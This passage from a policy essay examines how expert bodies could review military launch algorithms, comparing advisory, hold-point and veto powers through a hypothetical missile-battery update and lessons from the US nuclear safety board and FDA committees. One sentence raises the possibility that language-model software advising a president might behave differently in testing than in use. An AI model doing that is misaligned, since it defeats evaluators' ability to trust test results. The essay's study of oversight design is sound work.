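|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the programme | Full and early | Days or weeks | Low | Engineers and the programme manager |
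| Under the defence minister | Good, if the minister orders it | Weeks or months | Moderate | The approving authority |
| Under the legislature | Partial; the ministry can delay it | Months or years | High from the ministry, lower from party politics | Committees that control money |
| Independent agency | Good, if a law guarantees it | Weeks or months, once staffed | High | Ministry and legislature, if the law gives it a role |
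| International | Methods and summaries, rarely code | Years | High from any one ministry, but states choose the members | Diplomats and governments seeking a common standard |

Advisers inside the programme can correct a requirement before anyone writes code for it. But they need the programme manager's goodwill, which makes it hard for them to recommend cancellation.

An advisory body under the minister can directly advise the person who can stop a weapon. At the Pentagon, such a body could send its findings to the AI Futures Steering Committee. According to LawAI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires this committee, through which senior officials will set policy on evaluating advanced AI and managing its risks. Those officials could act on the findings, but they could not provide an outside opinion themselves.

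Advisers to a legislature are free to embarrass the ministry but may struggle to see its classified information. War on the Rocks argues that Congress has no legal means of forcing the executive to comply with a statute and has to rely on funding, oversight and impeachment. It reports that the Trump administration has openly refused to follow parts of the previous defence act. Small funding restrictions can also work. Under the House navigation provision, for example, a service secretary whose budget did not fully fund the equipment could spend only 90 per cent of the office's travel allowance.

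Expert advice could also improve the questions that legislators ask. The House text requires a briefing by March 2027 on satellite terminals that would use AI to combine sensor data for missile defence. The listed topics include delay, tracking, cybersecurity, testing and cost, but not specifically false tracks or whether the combined sensors could make the same mistake.

An independent agency could employ people who study the same launch software for years. It would need legislation, a budget and enough specialists with security clearances who did not come from the contractors, so it could take years to establish. An international body would have the least access and would be best suited to developing common methods.

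For most countries, the best arrangement is probably a small body under the minister, with a legal right to see code and test data and to report to the legislature. An independent agency would be better if a minister had a history of ignoring or dismissing advisers. A country with either arrangement could also join an international consortium.

### The disciplines and their questions

None of these proposals lists the professions that an advisory body on launch algorithms would need. The list below is based on the steps between detecting a target and firing, and on the failures of past systems.

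| Discipline | Question |
|---|---|
| Sensor physics | What harmless object or weather could look like an attack? |
| Statistics | How often do the sensors make the same mistake, and how much data supports that figure? |
| Software safety | What happens if a message is late, missing or wrong? |
| Machine learning | Which conditions are missing from the training data? |
| Human factors | Can a tired operator understand the display and refuse in the time available? |
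| Weapon operations | Will crews use the system as the designers expect? |
| Air traffic or space operations | What else will be flying when the system is on? |
| Law | Can the system spare civilians as the law requires? |
| Strategy and intelligence | How would an enemy react to the rule, or exploit it? |
| Computer security | Who could alter the code or feed it false data? |

Examining the machine-learning question can reveal large differences in performance. Just Security reports that in early tests the Pentagon's Maven system correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent of the time in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

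A core of five or six of the ten members could handle routine reviews and call in the others when needed. Reviewing a ship's gun requires someone who understands civilian air traffic, while reviewing nuclear warning software requires an expert on missile launches and another on how leaders behave in a crisis. If software built on a large language model were to advise a president, the machine-learning specialist would also have to ask whether the software might behave differently in a test than in use.

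The list has no ethicist, because the approving authority should choose and sign the ratio of harms. An ethicist could still help expose the assumptions behind that choice.

### Advice, a hold point or a veto

If the body can only advise, the programme continues during the review. Under a hold point, the programme waits for the approving authority's decision. If the experts have a veto, the programme stops until they agree.

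Suppose, for illustration, that an advisory body reviews 1,000 updates, of which 100 have a serious flaw. It objects to 70 of the flawed updates and, by mistake, to 90 of the 900 sound ones. If the body can only advise, a hurried programme office accepts half of its objections, more or less at random. If updates instead wait at a hold point, the approving authority has time to study the body's reasons, and accepts 80 per cent of the correct objections and 30 per cent of the mistaken ones.

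| Power | Flawed updates fielded | Sound updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 0 |
| Advice only | 65 | 45 |
| Hold point | 44 | 27 |
| Veto | 30 | 90 |

On these figures, the hold point is better than advice in both columns. The veto stops another 14 flawed updates but blocks another 63 sound ones, so it is worth having only if a flawed update does more than four and a half times as much harm as losing a sound one. That is almost certainly true for nuclear launch software, but it may not be for a ship that needs protection from a new missile.

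The result depends on the approving authority judging objections reasonably well. If the authority rejects them all, a hold point only causes delay. A duty to respond in writing makes it harder for the authority to reject every objection unnoticed.

A veto would also make the experts an approving authority. They would share the blame if they blocked a defence that might have saved lives, and voters could not remove them. Kelly's bill avoids part of this problem by giving the veto to a public official. An advisory body with a hold point could work alongside a test director with a veto, since the director would judge whether the weapon meets its standard and the advisers could question the standard itself.

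Hold points need a time limit, because a body that never finishes its review has a veto in practice. Thirty days might be enough for an ordinary update. If the approving authority allows an urgent update to be used before the review, that permission should also expire after a fixed period.

### A software update from two sensor reports to one

A hypothetical missile-defence battery protects an air base. In automatic mode, it fires when both its radar and its infrared sensor detect an incoming missile, unless the operator stops it. An enemy then introduces a low-flying missile that the infrared sensor detects eight seconds late. The air force asks for an update that would let the battery fire on radar detection alone.

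Under American rules, this update might never reach a senior official, because the battery appears to be exempt from senior approval. Kelly's certification rule would not cover it either. The programme office could also call the update minor, since it might change only one line of code.

The ministry therefore needs a list of changes that always go to the advisory body, however little code they involve. The list, which would cover this update, should include any change to the launch threshold, the number of independent reports, the training data or the fallback rule.

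At the requirement stage, the body would ask what the update is supposed to achieve and whether something else could achieve it. It would need intelligence on the missile and records from exercises. These might show that 40 per cent of the new missiles get through under the present rule and that 15 per cent would after the update. If the base expects four such missiles a year, the update would stop one more each year. The body would also ask whether a neighbouring radar could supply a second report in time. If so, it could recommend dropping the update before anyone wrote it.

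If not, the sensor expert and the statistician would ask how often the radar alone mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Suppose it does so once in 50,000 aircraft, and 500 aircraft pass each day. That is one mistake every 100 days. The second sensor now catches nearly all of these mistakes, but after the update only the operator could catch them. Even if operators stopped nine out of ten, the battery would fire at an aircraft about once every three years.

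Engineers can check the radar's error rate without firing anything, by running the new software on recorded data. For them to be 95 per cent confident that it makes fewer than one mistake in 50,000, the software would have to process about 150,000 recorded aircraft without a mistake, or ten months of traffic at this base. The body should ask for the raw recordings, not only the contractor's summary. It should also ask for two trials, one in which crews have the real number of seconds to veto a shot, and one in which a team imitates a missile on radar. The second would test whether the battery is easier to deceive than it was under the old rule, when an enemy had to deceive two sensors to make it waste its interceptors.

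The body could object to the update and propose a better version. Suppose most of the new missiles would approach over a strip of sea where only ten aircraft fly each day. If the one-report rule applied only there, the radar would make a mistake about once every 14 years, before accounting for operator vetoes. The lawyer and the air-traffic specialist would then ask whether airlines might reroute flights through that strip during a war.

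If the body can only advise, the programme office can install the unrestricted version immediately, despite the body's objection. If the body can impose a hold point, the office has to wait until the approving authority has read the objection, the figures and the alternative. The authority may still choose the unrestricted version, perhaps because an attack seems close, but it would know the likely aircraft losses. If the body has a veto, the office has to accept the restricted version or redesign its own, and the base remains under the old rule in the meantime.

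The body should continue its review after the update is fielded. The battery should record every radar report that led to a shot or a veto, and the body should compare these records with the forecast. If the estimate for the restricted version is right, there is a 2 per cent chance of a mistake in the first 100 days, so even one mistake would be a good reason to suspend the update and review it again. The body should also review it again if air traffic changes greatly.

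The same request for nuclear warning software should fail at the requirement stage. An update might, for example, let the software recommend a launch to a president after one satellite report, without waiting for radar. This would gain a few minutes, which matter little to a country whose submarines can retaliate later. The update could not be tested on recordings of real nuclear attacks, because there are none, and the damage from a mistake could not be confined to a strip of empty sea. Officers at NORAD dismissed the false alarms there by comparing one source with another, and this update would let a recommendation reach the president before anyone could make that comparison.

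## Ways to hold an advisory body to account, and how they have worked

The advisers in the missile-battery example could do their job only if the ministry gave them the radar recordings, a member with doubts felt free to voice them, and the approving authority read the objection before deciding. A minister who dislikes the advice can undermine all three conditions without abolishing the body. Advisers can also be at fault themselves, for instance by favouring a contractor that pays them.

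| Device | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Set appointment rules and fixed terms | A minister replaces members who give unwelcome advice |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Members favour a company or office that pays them |
| Balanced membership | Members share one party's loyalties or one profession's assumptions |
| Duty to respond | An official ignores advice without explaining why |
| Recorded dissent | A majority report conceals a serious doubt |
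| Public summaries of secret reports | Nobody outside learns that experts gave a warning |
| Reports to cleared legislators | The ministry alone can judge the secret findings |
| Protection for members who object | Members stay silent to keep their jobs or clearances |

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the best American test of most of these methods. Congress created it in 1988 to advise the energy secretary on safety at the plants and laboratories that make and maintain nuclear weapons. Like a body reviewing launch software, it deals with rare but terrible accidents, secret information and a department that wants to get on with production. However, it has no role in the safety of the weapons themselves or in launch software.

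### An adviser with legal powers

Some members of Congress wanted a full regulator for the weapons plants after the Chernobyl accident. Others feared that its safety orders could delay weapons production and amount to "unilateral disarmament". *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Offenhauer, 2009), a Library of Congress history, describes the resulting board as a compromise. The board could not give the Department of Energy orders, but it could demand information and require the secretary to answer its advice.

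The law gives the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board unusually strong powers for an adviser. According to the text of the law published by the board (2023), it can summon witnesses, station inspectors at the sites and set reporting requirements that bind the Secretary of Energy. It must review the design of every new facility before construction begins, but neither its objections nor an unfinished review may delay construction.

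### Terms, vacancies and dismissals

The president appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent, and at most three may belong to one party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. Members serve five-year terms, which Congress staggered so that one would end each year.

These rules make it hard for a president to pack the board but do little to stop a president from leaving seats empty. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reports that the board last had five members in 2017. A term starts when the previous one ends, even if nobody holds the seat, and one recent member took office almost two years into a five-year term.

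If one term ends each year and each replacement takes two years, two of the five seats are always empty. That leaves three members, the minimum for a quorum, so a single resignation stops the board from working normally. This happened in October 2023, and the board did not regain a quorum until July 2024.

In 2018 outside reviewers attributed the board's poor performance mainly to bitter relations among its members. Congress then barred members from staying past the end of their terms unless their departure would leave the board without a quorum. All the members from that period have left, but the rule has also made vacancies more likely. Officials told GAO that nominations and confirmations are too slow to keep up with the faster turnover.

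The board lost its quorum again in January 2025. The acting chairman's term ended in October, leaving Patricia Lee as the only member, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*. The Spokesman-Review reported that the board would lose its power to issue recommendations by January 2026, after a year without a quorum. Under the statute, this power seems to have lapsed sooner, because during that year a chair may issue a recommendation only if another member agrees, and after October there was no other member.

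The law requires a president who has not nominated a replacement within 180 days to explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, but it sets no penalty. A hold point could provide a stronger incentive to fill seats if it stayed in force when the advisory body lacked a quorum, because vacancies would then stop the minister's own project. If it lapsed instead, a hostile minister would have a reason to leave seats empty. The law would still need an exception for urgent defensive updates.

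Members of the Pentagon's own advisory boards have much less protection, because the defence secretary can dismiss most of them at will. In April 2025 Hegseth dismissed the members of all these boards, including the Defense Science Board, whose task force had examined Patriot. The department said its new strategic direction required fresh thinking. Lloyd Austin, his Democratic predecessor, had also dismissed hundreds of board members in 2021, after the outgoing administration made a series of late appointments.

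A new government can reasonably want different advisers on strategy. It has less reason to replace technical reviewers, because a radar's error rate does not depend on who is in office. Dismissing all the members at once also loses what they have learned about a particular program. Staggered terms would preserve some of that knowledge, provided the law also limited the grounds for dismissal.

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

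The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 sets the basic rules for most groups of outsiders who advise the American government. An agency must file a charter stating a committee's purpose before the committee meets, and renew it every two years to keep the committee going. Membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. The committee must announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, keep minutes and make its papers available. A federal official approves the agenda, attends each meeting and can adjourn it.

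The agency can close a meeting, or part of one, to discuss classified matters. It must give its reasons in writing, and the committee must publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The act exempts the Central Intelligence Agency's committees and groups made up wholly of federal employees, which would include the Pentagon's internal working group on autonomous weapons. Under government regulations, a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee generally does not have to meet in public.

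A Pentagon panel with outside members that advised on launch algorithms would normally come under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, but it could do nearly all its work in closed meetings. The Pentagon would not have to respond to the panel's advice, because the act requires a response only to committees that advise the president. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the president or a delegate must tell Congress what action the government proposes or why it proposes none.

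The balance requirement is also vague. A panel of five retired officers from five services might look balanced even though its members could make the same mistakes. The charter of a panel on launch software could instead list the disciplines that must be represented and limit how many members come from any one employer.

### Industry ties

In June 2026 the Pentagon named a new Defense Policy Board, which advises on strategy, and critics objected to its members' ties to the defence industry, as they had with earlier boards. In 2003 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, found that at least nine of the board's 30 members had links to companies that had won more than $76 billion in defence contracts over two years. Such links do not prove that anyone gave biased advice, and banning them all would exclude many people who understand weapons.

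Votes at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, provide better evidence about which financial ties matter. In a 2014 study, Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined the votes of about 1,400 members of the FDA's expert committees between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had about a 63 per cent chance of voting for the drug, compared with 52 per cent for members with no such interest. Members who also had interests in the company's competitors showed no bias towards the company.

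This result only partly applies to weapons. An adviser who works for several missile companies may have no reason to favour one of them, but all of them benefit if the ministry buys more missiles. The nuclear board's law is stricter and bars anyone with a significant financial relationship with the Energy Department or any of its contractors. A launch-software body could apply that rule to its voting members and still question contractors' engineers as witnesses.

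### What happens after a recommendation

The nuclear board's statute contains one of the most detailed duties to respond in American law:

1. The board sends the secretary a draft and allows 30 days for comments.
2. It issues the final recommendation and publishes it, unless the material is secret.
3. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing, and the board may allow 45 more.
4. If the secretary rejects any part, the board must reaffirm or revise its advice. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, and must publish the reasons and send them to Congress.
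5. The secretary has 90 days to produce a plan for whatever he or she has accepted, and normally a year to carry it out.

If the board finds an imminent or severe threat, the decision goes to the president.

Even without extensions, about five and a half months can pass between a draft and a plan. That is reasonable for a building that will stand for decades, but a missile-defence program could change twice in that time. An advisory body for launch software would need deadlines of days or weeks for most updates.

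Energy secretaries accepted every formal recommendation the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board made in its first 20 years, according to Offenhauer, who wrote a history of the board under an agreement with it. Later recommendations had mixed results. The table combines accounts from the Department of Energy, the board and the trade press, including Leone's *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety* (2019) and the department's *Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision and Reasoning* (2021).

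| Recommendation | Subject | Secretary's decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-1 | Accident hazards at Pantex, the warhead assembly plant | Accepted | Board closed it in January 2025 |
| 2019-2 | Worker safety at the Savannah River tritium plant | Rejected | Board required yearly progress reports; the 2026 report did not arrive |
| 2020-1 | The department's nuclear safety rules | Accepted in part | Department finished 11 of 17 steps before October 2024, then delayed three |
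| 2023-1 | Moving radioactive material within sites | Accepted | Department issued a plan with six products and delivered one in August 2025 |

The board's perfect early record probably exaggerates its influence. The board tries to settle problems informally first, and it may avoid formal recommendations it expects the secretary to refuse. Accepting a recommendation also takes little effort until somebody does the work. The rejected tritium recommendation still had an effect, because the board used its separate power to demand reports and kept asking about the plant for years.

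### Agreement rates at the drug regulator

The FDA's committees of outside experts vote on whether a drug is safe and effective enough, but the agency makes the decision. A 2019 study by Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross covered 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015, on drugs, medical devices and other products. The agency departed from its committees' advice 22 per cent of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the committee recommended.

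A 2023 study by Joshua Daval and colleagues covered only drugs, from 2010 to 2021, and found that the agency's actions matched 88 per cent of the votes. The agency eventually approved 97 per cent of new drugs that had won a favourable vote and about a third of those that committees had voted against. The two studies' results differ partly because they covered different products and years. A company may return with better evidence after an unfavourable vote, so a later approval does not necessarily mean that the agency ignored the original advice.

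Neither rate measures how often the experts changed the agency's mind. Suppose 80 of 100 drugs are easy cases, on which the committee and the agency would reach the same answer independently. On the other 20, the agency ignores the committee, and the two agree half the time by chance. They would then agree on 90 of the 100 drugs, although the committee had no influence.

A committee may be useful even if its agreement rate with the agency is low, because its advice can persuade the agency to add a warning or order another trial while still approving the drug. The agency also chooses many of the questions it sends to committees. Daval and colleagues found that the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. If an agency stopped asking about its most controversial cases, its agreement rate could rise even as it used experts less.

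A defence ministry could measure an advisory body's influence more directly. Before each review, the programme office would record the threshold, test plan and fallback it intended to use, and the approving authority would later record what was approved. If the office had planned to fire at a 90 per cent probability of attack and raised this to 99 per cent after advice, the record would show the change. The body would also need the power to choose some of its own subjects, so that the office could not avoid difficult questions by not referring them.

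Agreement rates also don't show who was right when an agency and its advisers disagreed. In November 2020, no member of an FDA committee voted yes when asked whether the main trial showed that aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, worked. The agency approved the drug in June 2021 on the different ground that it reduced a protein in the brain, and three committee members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the 2023 study. The manufacturer announced in 2024 that it would stop selling the drug. Drug advisers can at least compare such decisions with later trials on thousands of patients, but advisers on nuclear launch software will hopefully never have equivalent evidence from real use.

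### Access to secrets and reports to Congress

A duty to respond is of little use if advisers cannot see what they are supposed to judge. In May 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that restricted the nuclear board's access to information. The department said its previous manual had blurred the difference between its own job as regulator and the board's as adviser. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found restrictions in the order that were not in the statute. Congress amended the law in December 2019 to confirm the board's access, and the department replaced the order in June 2020.

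Reports to legislators therefore helped, but the amendment came 19 months after the order. The law now allows the secretary to refuse information only to people who lack a clearance or do not need the information for their duties. Twice a year, the board and the secretary must each tell the congressional defence committees about any written requests the secretary has refused.

In July 2026 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that its access problems were the worst in its history. The Department of Energy had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. The board could not review the testers that protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray electrical energy. Officials described the material they withheld as internal, outside the board's mission, or "pre-decisional", meaning it concerned decisions they had not yet made.

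The law might support withholding material as outside the board's mission, but it does not exempt documents merely because they are internal. Withholding documents as "pre-decisional" would especially damage a review of launch software, which is most useful while the software is still easy to change.

The department's own figures look better. The Department of Energy (2026) says that in fiscal year 2025 it gave the board more than 3,000 documents in response to 181 requests and answered 13 reporting requirements. That year ended in September 2025, before the refusals described in the letter, so both accounts may be accurate. The number of documents also doesn't show whether the missing ones were important.

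When its findings are classified, an advisory body should write two reports, a full one for legislators with clearances and a summary for everyone else. Unlike the Patriot task force's public summary, this summary should state how many recommendations the ministry accepted, refused or left unanswered, and how long each answer took. Publishing these figures need not reveal a threshold or a weakness in a sensor. If the ministry refused to release even these figures, the body could at least report the refusal to the legislators.

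### Dissent on a secret panel

A majority report can leave out the most important estimate. Suppose four advisers estimate that a launch program has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false launch each year, and a fifth estimates 1 in 100. If the official they advise trusts all five equally, the average of their estimates is about 1 in 480, roughly 20 times the majority's figure. The fifth adviser may be wrong, but the official needs to see that estimate and the reasons for it.

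The FDA's committee members vote individually and usually explain their votes. Zhang and her co-authors found that the agency was more likely to depart from a divided committee's advice, which suggests that officials pay attention to how firm the advice is. The nuclear board publishes the results of its written votes and members' comments. A launch-software body could include its votes and members' comments in its classified report, and give the number of dissenters, but not their arguments, in its public one.

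Members with security clearances take a greater risk when they object. Parnas could publish his reasons for resigning from the 1985 panel because he had not drawn on secrets. An adviser who found a flaw in a real launch program could not publish it, and might lose a clearance, and the work that depends on it, by objecting. Members of a secret body therefore need a lawful way to take a disagreement to someone outside the programme.

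Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels for raising concerns that only pass them upwards from those that try to resolve them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, has the second kind. A panel of three people, ideally with relevant expertise and from outside the objector's chain of command, examines the technical disagreement, and the objector can appeal. She also recommends letting a representative present the case so that the objector can remain anonymous, although colleagues on a body of ten specialists could probably guess who had raised a point about radar.

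Whistleblower law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but an engineer who thinks a program has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disastrous error may struggle to show that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. For launch software, that protection should cover reports to the inspector general and to cleared legislators, but not publication of the design, which would itself be dangerous.

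### A binding board for a centralised AI project

Hastings-Woodhouse drew on the nuclear board to design oversight for a different kind of secret programme, one that might arise if the American government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual tasks). The president would appoint civilian technical experts to her safety board, much as the nuclear board's members are appointed.

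This board would have much more power than the nuclear board. Developers would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, before and after the main training of a model, before using it within the project, and before giving it access to more systems or data. The project could proceed at each point only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Junior technical staff could also halt training briefly, but a longer pause would need more senior approval.

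A board with these powers is an approving authority, not an advisory body, so the arguments about an expert veto apply to it. Vacancies like the nuclear board's would also be a much bigger problem, because a department can carry on without advice, but if a board that must approve every stage loses its members, the project stops or somebody finds a way around the board. The design would therefore need a rule for empty seats, which the nuclear board's law does not provide.

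Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to elected officials and diplomats, though she accepts that the two overlap. They also overlap in launch software, because experts can measure its error rate but the approving authority has to decide what ratio of harms to accept.

Another of her ideas, which would suit an ordinary advisory body, is to have one team estimate the risk at each stage and other people decide whether to accept it. An engineer who has to defend a decision to proceed may be tempted to lower the estimate. If a separate team had already recorded a higher figure, the engineer would have to explain the difference.

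### Who answers for a bad launch

If a missile battery shoots down an airliner after experts have reviewed its software, the approving authority remains responsible for the decision to field it. Commanders also remain responsible for switching on an automatic mode in the wrong place. But an investigation should still distinguish between several possible failures:

- If the advisers warned of the fault and the official overruled them, the official's written reasons become the main evidence.
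- If the programme office withheld the test data, the person who withheld them should answer for that.
- If a contractor changed the code after the review, the advisers' approval does not cover the new version. The office that accepted the change without another review should answer for it.
- If the advisers had the right data and missed a fault that a competent reviewer would have found, they failed professionally. They might lose their seats, but this does not excuse the official.

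Legal liability for every bad outcome would be a poor way to discipline advisers. Many experts would refuse to serve, and the rest would have a strong reason to object to everything, since nobody sues an adviser over a defence the ministry never fielded. A single outcome is also weak evidence about the quality of advice. If a panel correctly estimates one false launch in 100 years, there is still about a 5 per cent chance of a false launch in the first five years.

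Advisers should answer for the quality of their work. Before each review ends, they could record which data they examined, what they were unable to see and how many false tracks they expect the system to produce each month. Investigators could then compare the forecast with the system's logs without waiting for an accident. If a panel predicted two false tracks a month and the system produced 20, the panel would have to explain the difference.

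The same division of responsibility would apply to nuclear warning software, but it would be harder to enforce. A president who ordered a launch on a false warning would be formally responsible, but would have had little to go on except the software's assessment. In substance, the president would share responsibility with the officials who approved the software and any who refused advice to require a second source. There might be nobody left to hold an inquiry after a nuclear war, so a legislature would have to question those officials while the system's false alarms had not yet led to a launch.
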